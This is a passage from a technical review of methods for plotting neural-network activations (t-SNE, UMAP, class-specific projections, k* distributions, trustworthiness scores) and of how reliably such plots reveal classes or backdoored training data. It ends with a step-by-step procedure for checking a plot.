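This is closer to what an auditor needs than a plot in which the poison has its own colour, because the suspicious region led to the trigger. But it is a single demonstration by people who had planted the backdoor. They didn't show the same plot for a clean network, so we can't tell how often bags and trousers appear side by side without a backdoor. The sample also contained triggered images. An auditor with only clean test images wouldn't have seen those dots, and would need to plot the suspect training data instead.

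Computing the distances for this plot took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer. The time grows with the square of the number of images, so 10,000 images would take around seven hours without an approximation.

DeepView is the only method here with a clear independent comparison. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared it with two other ways of drawing a classifier's decision regions, using synthetic and real data, in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*. They found that none of the three was consistently best. They compared the coloured regions, so their results don't show how reliably readers could find a backdoor. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) builds on DeepView to plot language models.

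### One axis for each class

Hoyt and Owen, in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, keep the projection linear and use the labels only to choose the axes. For each class, they run PCA on that class's activations alone and take the first component. They choose its sign so that the class's mean lies further along it than the overall mean. A plot of cars and trucks uses the car component as one axis and the truck component as the other.

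Such a plot shows how two chosen classes lie relative to each other at a given layer. Unlike t-SNE, it allows new images to be added without moving the old ones. But the two directions need not be perpendicular, and in early layers they nearly coincided, so dots of every class fell close to a diagonal line.

In a 15-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, trucks had positive coordinates on the car axis at layer 30 and negative ones by layer 46. The layers in between had pushed cars and trucks, two similar classes, apart. Planes and ships stayed near zero on both axes. In late layers, each class formed a long streak pointing away from a shared centre, unlike the compact clumps seen in neural collapse.

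Hoyt and Owen also made t-SNE plots of successive layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test images of bags formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49, one of purses with raised handles and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by the last layers. Training does not reward the network for distinguishing these kinds of bag, so it is plausible that the difference faded. A histogram along the bags' own axis still had two peaks in the last layer, but they nearly touched.

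The class axes showed two kinds of sandals that t-SNE had not drawn as two clear groups. At intermediate layers, the histogram for sandals had two peaks, and the extreme images were flat sandals at one end and high-heeled ones at the other.

In the final CIFAR-10 plot, the ten classes formed narrow, well-separated clusters, and many misclassified images lay inside the cluster of another class, often near one of its tips. For example, some cats that the network had confidently classified as dogs lay at one end of the dog cluster. The network classified 88 of the 1,000 test cats as dogs, with varying confidence. This layer outputs ten class probabilities, so a cat confidently classified as a dog has almost the same ten numbers as a real dog. Its position in the plot is faithful to the layer, but it reflects the network's classification and doesn't show whether earlier layers still represented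 the image as a cat. In the preceding plot, which showed an earlier layer, cats and dogs were still closely connected.

No independent comparison of these class axes appears to exist, and Hoyt and Owen present them as a tool for exploration.

### Mixing variance with class prediction

A related method chooses both axes together. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, call it principal covariates classification. Let the rows of $X$ be the data points and the rows of $Z$ the class scores that some classifier gives them. The method looks for a matrix $P$ that turns each point into two coordinates, and a matrix $Q$ that predicts the class scores from those coordinates, by minimising

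$$\ell = \alpha\, \| X - X P P^\top \|^2 + (1-\alpha)\, \| Z - X P Q \|^2 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error that PCA minimises, and the second is the error in recovering the class scores. The mixing parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, with $\alpha = 1$ giving PCA and $\alpha = 0$ using only the scores. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest 0.5 when the classes are balanced and both tables have the same scale. To see the boundary between two classes, they suggest a low value such as 0.05. Otherwise they choose the value with the lowest loss, ideally by cross-validation.

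The layout comes from the leading eigenvectors of $\alpha XX^\top + (1-\alpha) ZZ^\top$. We can apply this to the earlier example with brightness, sharpness and a low-variance class direction. Suppose the class score depends only on the class direction, and we scale it to match the total variance of the data, 165.04. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the three directions then count as follows:

| Direction | Weight in PCA | Weight at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
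|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100 | 50 |
| Sharpness | 64 | 32 |
| Class | 1.04 | 83.04 |

The class direction becomes the horizontal axis and brightness the vertical one. Any $\alpha$ below about 0.72 would bring the class direction into the plot. Linear discriminant analysis would also find the class direction, but with two classes it produces only one axis. In this plot, the second axis still shows ordinary variation, so a reader can see how the property the classifier uses relates to the largest differences in the data.

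Jorgensen and colleagues tested the method mostly on chemistry data. In one task, they plotted X-ray spectra of sulphur compounds and trained a simple classifier on the two plotted coordinates to tell whether the sulphur was part of an aromatic structure. On held-out compounds, the classifier was right 48% of the time with PCA, 73% with linear discriminant analysis and 77% with their method. Because these compounds were held out, the result doesn't just reflect labels the method had already seen.

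The method did much worse on handwritten digits, where UMAP separated the classes far better without using labels. Two straight axes can't keep ten classes apart, as with a collapsed classifier, so the method is best suited to questions with two or three classes. The developers ran these tests themselves, none of the tests used a network's activations, and there seems to be no independent comparison.

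### Labels that decide which errors to allow

Supervised UMAP combines the usual neighbour graph with one built from the labels. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) measured how well classes could be told apart after reducing images with 784 pixel values to two dimensions. With supervised UMAP, the error rate was 1.8% for training images and 16.2% for test images. Without labels it was 14.5% and 24.7%. Supervision therefore helped with new images, but the training plot looked much cleaner than the test results justified. (Jorgensen and colleagues, citing a 2022 study of single-cell data, write that supervision doesn't change UMAP's performance much. It clearly did here.)

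Colange, Peltonen and colleagues (2020) use labels more cautiously in *Steering Distortions to Preserve Classes and Neighbors in Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*. Their method, ClassNeRV, tries to put the unavoidable false and missed neighbours where they distort the class structure least.

Like t-SNE, it turns distances into neighbour probabilities, $p$ in the data and $q$ in the plot. At its strongest setting it minimises

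$$\sum_{\text{same class}} \Big( p \log\frac{p}{q} + q - p \Big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{different classes}} \Big( q \log\frac{q}{p} + p - q \Big).$$

The first sum mainly penalises missed neighbours within a class, which would split the class. The second mainly penalises false neighbours from different classes, which would make the classes appear to mix. For a pair with $p = 0.1$ that the plot draws so far apart that $q = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.36 if both points have the same label and 0.09 if they don't. For a pair drawn too close together, with the values of $p$ and $q$ swapped, the penalties are reversed. The smaller penalty on less harmful errors still helps to keep classes next to each other when they touch in the data. The setting $\varepsilon$ controls how much the penalties depend on the labels, which have no effect at $\varepsilon = 0$.

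Colange and colleagues tested it on 1,559 recordings of spoken letters, each described by 617 numbers. Some letters sound alike, so the 26 classes overlap even in the full data. A classifier that used the ten nearest neighbours in the full data recognised only 45% of the Vs, mistaking 22% for B and 20% for D. The table gives the same classifier's overall accuracy in the full data and in each plot.

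| Where the classifier found its neighbours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full data, 617 dimensions | 83.3% |
| NeRV, the version without labels | 71.0% |
| Neighbourhood component analysis | 83.3% |
| ClassNeRV | 91.9% |
| ClassiMap, an older method with a similar aim | 96.8% |
| Supervised UMAP | 99.4% |
| Supervised Isomap | 100% |

A plot with 100% accuracy is unfaithful because it separates letters that the data doesn't. ClassNeRV also made the classes look more distinct than they are, but by less, and it kept similar-sounding letters next to each other. Neighbourhood component analysis matched the original accuracy of 83.3% but mixed letters such as Q and V that were distinct in the data, so matching the original accuracy doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

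ClassNeRV's developers also ran it on handwritten digits with random labels, a test much like the shuffled-label control for class distances, and saw no obvious separation of the random classes. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to see where labelled classes touch. However, the developers ran the comparison with nine other methods themselves, and they used speech features, digits and an artificial globe, not network activations.

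### Counting neighbours without a plot

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, use the full activations instead of a projection. For each point, they rank all the others by distance from it and record the position of the first one from a different class as the point's $k^*$. If the four nearest neighbours share the point's class and the fifth doesn't, $k^*$ is 5. They divide each value by the size of the class to make the values easier to compare, and the values for all points in a class form its $k^*$ distribution.

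They distinguish three patterns by the skewness of this distribution, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation:

- In a *clustered* class, most points are deep among their own kind and have high values, with a tail of low ones at the edge. The skewness is below −0.5.
- An *overlapped* class has some points deep inside it and others in a region shared with another class. The values are spread fairly evenly, with a skewness between −0.5 and 0.5.
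- A *fractured* class is in several pieces with other classes in between, so nearly all values are low. The skewness is above 0.5.

The method can help when plots disagree. For the last layer of a ResNet-50, t-SNE and UMAP showed tight clusters of everyday objects, while PCA and Isomap (which preserves distances along the data's surface) showed overlapping ones. Using the method, Kotyan and colleagues found that whether the clusters were tight or overlapping depended on the class.

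| Class | Mean $k^*$, as a share of class size | Skewness | Pattern | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.62 | −0.99 | Clustered | 98.75% |
| Airplane | 0.57 | −0.84 | Clustered | 100% |
| Car | 0.45 | −0.17 | Overlapped | 93.75% |
| Truck | 0.44 | −0.20 | Overlapped | 98.75% |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 2.60 | Fractured | 97.5% |
| Dog | 0.14 | 2.88 | Fractured | 95% |

Fractured classes can still be easy for the network, as with the bicycles. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 935 were fractured in the ResNet-50, 56 were overlapped and nine were clustered. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, 604 were fractured, 153 were overlapped and 243 were clustered.

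The names of the patterns can mislead, because a class can count as fractured without being split into pieces. Suppose 16 equally large classes are mixed completely at random. About 94% of points then have a nearest neighbour from another class, and the skewness is about 4.2, so every class counts as fractured. Such mixing may be why all 1,000 classes counted as fractured in the ResNet-50's earlier layers. The mean helps to distinguish mixed classes from those that are split into pieces. With 80 images per class, complete mixing would give a mean of about 0.013, well below the 0.14 for dogs.

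Since $k^*$ stops at the first neighbour from another class, one stray image in the middle of a cluster can lower the values of many points around it. $k^*$ also uses only the order of the neighbours, so it can't measure how far apart two classes are, as Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. The blood cells and their impostor would therefore have identical $k^*$ distributions. A poisoned image that has the target class's label and sits among that class's points is treated as an ordinary member of the class. The method shows how deep each point lies inside its labelled class. It seems to have no independent evaluation yet.

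### Separation added on purpose

Some plots don't need to be faithful to the raw activations. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP-based search tool that takes an image and a text such as "a red apple" and returns similar images with that change. Users wanted to see whether a search had reached images of the right kind of object, but an ordinary UMAP plot of CLIP's image vectors tended to group pictures by artistic style.

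The tool therefore processes the vectors in three steps before running UMAP. It keeps the PCA dimensions that better distinguish the classes, moves the vectors closer to typical examples of their class, and applies independent component analysis to separate content from style. The classes were easier to tell apart in the resulting plot.

The second step alone could produce much of that improvement. Suppose two classes have means two standard deviations apart, so that about 16% of the points in each lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. Moving every point halfway to its class mean halves the spread and leaves the means in place, so the means are now four standard deviations apart and only 2.3% of the points are on the wrong side. CLIP's vectors haven't changed, so the new gap isn't evidence that CLIP separates the classes.

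Dravilas and colleagues call the pipeline a heuristic for improving class separation and warn against reading distances or directions from the plot. The cleaner plot shows which category a result belongs to, but it may hide why a search failed. The search still ranks images by their similarity in CLIP's original space, so if CLIP confuses style with content, the unprocessed plot is more likely to show it.

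Their user study doesn't show whether the pipeline helps. Eight students found the target image in 87.5% of attempts with the full interface and 37.5% with a basic one, but the full interface also added suggested prompts, word clouds and other aids. Most of the students said the prompt suggestions were the most useful part. The plot helped them understand how the system groups images, though one said it "explains the structure, but I cannot use it quickly".

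## Can readers judge a network from its plot, and how can a plot be checked?

People don't seem to judge networks reliably from plots of their activations, although the evidence is limited. Standard quality scores can reveal a bad plot, but a plot with meaningless shapes can also score well. Better checks use the full activations and take little extra work once those have been recorded.

### How researchers read the plots

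Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list 45 articles that used t-SNE or UMAP to plot what a network had learned. They say the usual reasoning is that if a network has learned different representations for different inputs, the inputs should land in different parts of the plot, so separate groups suggest that the network extracts the right features. The 45 articles are examples and don't show how common the practice is or how often it led to a wrong conclusion.

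To show that the reasoning can fail, Draganov and Dohn trained a VGG11 image classifier on handwritten digits with a low learning rate and plotted its last convolutional layer at four points during training. The network's accuracy was above 90% at three points and 72% at the other. They showed the plots to colleagues in their department, and only about half could pick out the one from the point with 72% accuracy.

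This is a very informal test. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so the colleagues did about twice as well as chance. Draganov and Dohn don't report how many colleagues they asked, so we can't tell how likely guessing alone was to produce this result. If ten people guessed at random, the chance that five or more would be right is about 8%, but with 20 people, the chance that ten or more would be right is only 1.4%. The test also used a single network and dataset.

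The plots may have been correct, since the plotted layer of the VGG11 could have separated the digits before the later layers learned to use the separation. A linear probe at each of the four points would have shown whether it did. The test still suggests that a clean plot of one layer is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole network.

Draganov and Dohn also give simpler examples with known answers. UMAP produced much the same plot for a flat sheet of points, a sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and a sheet with extreme noise in the third dimension. Conversely, when they added 10 or 20 points to a rolled-up sheet, the UMAP plot changed considerably, even though the new points lay exactly on the sheet's surface and didn't change its shape. PCA and Isomap handled both cases correctly.

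They do think readers can infer something from a UMAP plot. They conjecture that UMAP approximately solves a modified form of locally linear embedding, an older method that describes each point as a weighted mix of its neighbours and then looks for dot positions that fit the same weights. If so, two dots that are close together have activations with strongly overlapping neighbourhoods. Their experiments support the conjecture on samples of at most 1,000 points, but they haven't proved it, and they couldn't reproduce t-SNE in the same way.

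Readers can also mistake patterns a method tends to produce for features of the data. Machado dos Reis (2026), in *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, calls these patterns visual signatures. Largely regardless of the data, t-SNE tends to fill a rough disc with clusters separated by even strips of white space, and UMAP tends to draw tight clumps far apart. In one of his examples, two classes of Fashion-MNIST images overlap in an Isomap plot but are clearly separate in a t-SNE plot of the same images. Someone who sees only one of these plots can't tell that the other method gives a different result.

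### Misuse and careful exploration

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed how researchers use these methods in visual analytics, a field that combines automatic analysis with interactive charts. They found 312 papers and kept 136 after screening. Two coders recorded each paper's projection method, the tasks it was used for and the stated reason for choosing it. Their initial agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they resolved their disagreements in three rounds of discussion.

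Jeon and colleagues then used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit which tasks. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They judged PCA and multidimensional scaling more suitable for comparing cluster density, class separation, and distances between points or clusters. They counted it as misuse to use either pair of methods for the other pair's tasks.

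t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the first three tasks but did so much less often for the other four. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, though about half of the papers using PCA or multidimensional scaling misused those as well. Over 40% of papers gave no reason for their choice. The pattern was similar among papers published after two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

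These results depend on a rather coarse division of tasks. Jeon and colleagues ignored settings such as perplexity because nearly all the papers did not report them. Based on a user study, they count finding outliers as a suitable use of t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far out an outlier can appear. Jeon and colleagues also prefer PCA for judging class separation, although a PCA plot can miss classes that a probe separates almost perfectly.

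The coding also didn't account for whether a paper confirmed its reading by other means. A researcher who noticed separate classes in a t-SNE plot and then verified them with a probe would still count as misusing t-SNE. The review therefore shows that many researchers use these plots for questions the plots are poorly suited to, but not how many of their conclusions are wrong.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, which gave some idea of the causes. Eight had tuned t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, with well-separated groups. Four had changed settings without understanding what they did. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight researchers who specialise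 in dimensionality reduction. Five blamed the polished software available for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes the alternatives seem like hard work.

The samples are small, and few of the practitioners worked on neural networks. Still, the hand-tuning is worrying for anyone reading a published plot.

Jeon and colleagues doubt that more papers giving advice will help. They instead propose tutorials, workshops and software that warns users about unsuitable settings. For immediate use, they recommend identifying the task, choosing a method and a quality score that suit it, tuning the settings to improve the score, and then marking the points that the plot distorts.

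There is still a good case for exploring data with t-SNE and UMAP, because a method can be good at finding clusters even if it represents the distances between them poorly. In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison, t-SNE preserved near neighbours better than the other methods. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lause, Berens and Kobak as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP represent large-scale structure poorly, but that paper's subtitle is "2D embeddings of single-cell data do make sense".

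The double clumps in Rauber and colleagues' t-SNE plot of house numbers were useful because, without them, the researchers might never have thought to remove the difference in contrast and retrain the network. If the clumps had been an artefact, they would have wasted an afternoon or so. The risk is much greater when researchers draw a conclusion from a plot without testing it.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

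The most common scores for a plot's local accuracy are trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, and continuity, which penalises missed ones. For each point $i$, let $F_i$ be its false neighbours and $M_i$ its missed neighbours among the $k$ nearest. Rank all the other points by their distance from $i$. Write $r_{ij}$ for the rank of point $j$ in the activations and $\hat r_{ij}$ for its rank in the plot. Then, as Machado dos Reis gives them with slightly different symbols,

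$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in F_i} (r_{ij} - k),$$

$$C = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in M_i} (\hat r_{ij} - k).$$

When $k = 10$, a false neighbour that is really the eleventh nearest adds only 1 to the sum, but one that is really the five-thousandth nearest adds 4,990. The factor in front of the sum scales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible, if $k$ is less than half of $n$.

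Suppose five points, A to E, lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A plot leaves the first four in place but draws E at −0.4, right beside A. With $k = 1$, the factor is $2/(5 \times 6) = 1/15$.

| Point | True nearest neighbour | Nearest in the plot | Added to the trustworthiness sum | Added to the continuity sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | E | 3 (E is really fourth) | 1 (B is now second) |
| B | A | A | 0 | 0 |
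| C | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| D | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| E | D | A | 3 (A is really fourth) | 3 (D is now fourth) |

Trustworthiness is $1 - 6/15 = 0.60$ and continuity is $1 - 4/15 \approx 0.73$. Trustworthiness is lower because A and E are each other's farthest points in the data, so both false neighbours get the maximum penalty, while A's true neighbour B is still the second-nearest point to A in the plot.

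Now suppose E appears at 1,000 in the plot instead. Every point has the same nearest neighbour as in the data, so both scores are a perfect 1, even though the gap between D and E has grown from 5 to 993. Neither score can detect an exaggerated gap if the neighbours stay the same. Exaggerated gaps are among the main faults of t-SNE plots.

An average over all the points can also hide a minority of badly placed points. If 50 poisoned images among 10,000 have the worst possible neighbours and everything else is perfect, trustworthiness is still 0.995. An auditor should calculate each point's penalty and colour the dots by it.

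### High scores for meaningless shapes

Machado dos Reis tested how far a good score can be trusted by making bad plots that score well. Most scores change in jumps when a dot moves, so a program can't raise them by following their slope. He therefore trained one network to predict each dot's score and a second network to place the dots where the predicted score was high. The second network imitated an ordinary projection for its first 10 passes through the data and was then free to move the dots. He ran 480 versions of the experiment, using six datasets and four projection methods, and measured 17 scores each time.

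On a dataset of human movements, many of the dots collapsed towards a corner of the plot and the classes were poorly separated. Yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 in the plot designed to maximise it, and continuity fell by 0.01 in the plot designed to maximise that. Other scores were less misleading. For example, a measure of the overlap between the true and plotted neighbour lists fell by almost 0.2.

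People would probably reject those plots on sight, so he also made some that looked normal. He linked nearby points with springs and ran five rounds of a layout program, which spread the points into more familiar shapes. One plot of handwritten digits looked like a symmetrical dumbbell and another formed a circle, although the original projections showed no such structures. The extra step barely changed most of the scores.

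For handwritten digits, the plots designed for high trustworthiness scored as follows, before the spring layout:

| Starting projection | Trustworthiness, before → after | Share of true neighbours kept | Share of dots nearest their own class's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomap | 0.763 → 0.910 | 0.151 → 0.292 | 0.494 → 0.272 |
| UMAP | 0.940 → 0.931 | 0.414 → 0.348 | 0.845 → 0.526 |
| t-SNE | 0.951 → 0.935 | 0.444 → 0.338 | 0.804 → 0.515 |

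The first row shows that the altered Isomap plot kept almost twice as many true neighbours as the original, so its trustworthiness score had some basis. But the plot also scattered the classes, and readers could not have learned anything about the digits from its overall shape.

Machado dos Reis compares such scores to summary statistics like the mean, which can be the same for very different datasets. A low score is a good reason to discard a plot, but a high score doesn't mean that any particular pattern in it is real. He suggests checking several scores that tend not to rise together. For example, trying to raise the neighbour scores usually made the distance scores worse. But this check doesn't always work. In the t-SNE row, the correlation between true and plotted distances rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.725, and only the class-based scores and the share of true neighbours fell much.

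His plots came from a network trained to improve a score, unlike plots from t-SNE with ordinary settings. But Jeon and colleagues' third step, tuning the settings to improve a score, is a mild version of the same thing. It is safer to tune on one score and judge the result on another.

### Where did the clusters go?

A plot may also fail to show clusters that someone expected. To help find the cause, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* divides t-SNE and UMAP into a relationship phase, which sets how strongly each pair of points should attract, and a mapping phase, which places the points in the plot. If the links from the first phase already mix the classes, no layout based on those links can be expected to separate the classes.

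The method measures this with two quantities borrowed from search engines. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points of its own class:

$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ linked to } i,\ \text{same class}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} w_{ij}} .$$

Suppose a point has links of weight 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two weakest lead to another class. Its precision is $1.6/2.0 = 80\%$. Counting links without their weights would give 50%, which understates how strongly its own class attracts it. Recall measures how many points with the same label it is linked to, whatever the weights. Precision alone would favour tiny neighbourhoods, because the nearest points are the most likely to share a class. But a class linked only in tiny neighbourhoods can split into separate groups in the plot.

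Both quantities are available before the program draws the plot, so using them to compare settings saves time. Their values are also easy to interpret, unlike a stress of 0.2.

We can extend the idea by measuring the same thing at more stages. An analyst can compute neighbour label purity (the share of near neighbours with the same label, like Rauber and colleagues' neighbourhood hit) in the full activations, again after any preliminary PCA, and finally among the dots. The pattern of values suggests where to look:

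| Purity in the activations | Precision of the links | Purity in the plot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The layout mixed classes that the links kept apart |
| High | Low | Low | Preliminary PCA or the neighbour settings lost the classes |
| Low | Low | Low | The classes are mixed under this definition of distance |
| Low | Low | High | The plot shows more separation than the data has |

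Rauber and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plot mixed the classes far more than one would expect from the network's accuracy. Measuring class purity in the full activations would have shown whether t-SNE lost the separation between classes or the layer had already mixed them.

Precision and recall can't detect an exaggerated gap either, because they are identical for Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets and the originals.

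### Checks that use the full activations

A linear probe is the most direct way to check whether a layer contains a labelled property. It can succeed even when purity is low, because one direction may separate the classes perfectly while hundreds of noisy directions mix the neighbours. Only its score on held-out inputs is meaningful, because with 300 activations of 512 numbers each, the probe can fit practically any labels perfectly, including random ones.

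Probes are less useful for testing a cluster found in a plot. If someone draws a line through the middle of the PCA plot of a single round cloud of points, with no groups in it, and labels the two halves, a linear probe will recover the labels almost perfectly, even for new points, because a flat boundary separates the halves. High accuracy shows that the division corresponds to a direction in the activations, but not that there is a gap along that direction.

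A better test is to project new activations onto the line through the means of the two supposed groups and plot a histogram. A round cloud gives one hump in the middle, whereas two well-separated groups give two humps with a dip between them. Groups that lie close together won't show a dip, so its absence doesn't prove that there is only one group.

*HOLE* uses a method that needs no labels or chosen direction. The method starts with every activation as its own group and gradually raises a distance threshold. Whenever two activations are closer than the threshold, their groups merge. Random clumps tend to merge with their surroundings soon after they form, while well-separated clusters stay apart over a wide range of thresholds.

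This can expose an exaggerated gap. If points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 2 apart between them, each cluster forms at a threshold of 1 and the two merge at 2. The clusters therefore stay separate while the threshold doubles. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance does not change t-SNE's output, but the clusters then stay separate only while the threshold rises by 0.15%.

The weakness of this method is that a thin chain of points between two large clusters can join them early, and a lone outlier counts as a separate group for a long time. Ignoring very small groups helps, as does repeating the calculation without the most isolated points. The result also depends on the chosen distance measure, so a few very large values in a language model's activations can dominate the result, as they do in PCA.

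### A procedure for checking a plot

The checks work best in roughly this order, because the early ones are cheap and prevent mistakes that the later ones can't undo.

1. Write down the question, the layer, the method and the settings before making the first plot. This guards against choosing whichever plot looks cleanest. If the question only arose from looking at a plot, treat that plot as a source of ideas and use new inputs for the rest of the procedure.

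2. Use inputs that the network wasn't trained on, and look for activations of extreme length. Held-out inputs prevent memorised labels from passing for learned classes. Extreme activations can take over the axes. (An auditor looking for poison has to plot the suspect training data, but can add trusted inputs for comparison.)

3. Measure what the full activations contain. Train a probe if the property has labels, compute neighbour purity, and raise the distance threshold to see which groups last. These measurements catch structure that the plot hides, and they give the analyst something to compare it with.

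4. Draw the plot in a single colour first, then add the labels. Make the same plot for an untrained copy of the network. The first precaution stops colours from suggesting groups where there is only one cloud, and the second catches separation that was already present in the inputs.

5. Repeat the plot with at least five random seeds and several perplexities or numbers of neighbours, and with a random tenth of the points left out. This catches patterns that depend on chance, on one setting or on a few points. Compare which points stay together, since the positions of whole clusters often change. In one example in Machado dos Reis's thesis, the clusters of handwritten digits moved to very different places as the sample grew from 2,000 images to 100,000. Agreement between seeds rules out only unstable errors.

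6. Compute trustworthiness and continuity for each dot, along with a score based on distances. This catches false and missed neighbours, including any concentrated in the part of the plot that matters. If expected clusters are missing, compare purity and precision across the stages to find out where they disappeared.

7. Test the specific pattern in the full activations, using new inputs. For a gap, make the histogram along the line between the groups. For an outlier, rank its distance from the rest. These tests catch exaggerated gaps and hidden outliers, which good neighbour scores do not rule out. If the labels helped to build the coordinates, repeat everything with shuffled labels to see how much separation the method creates by itself.

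8. Look at the inputs in each group, guess what distinguishes them, and change it. This catches a wrong explanation of a real pattern. Rauber and colleagues did it by changing the images, and a researcher with access to the model can also alter the activations along the suspected direction and see whether the output changes.
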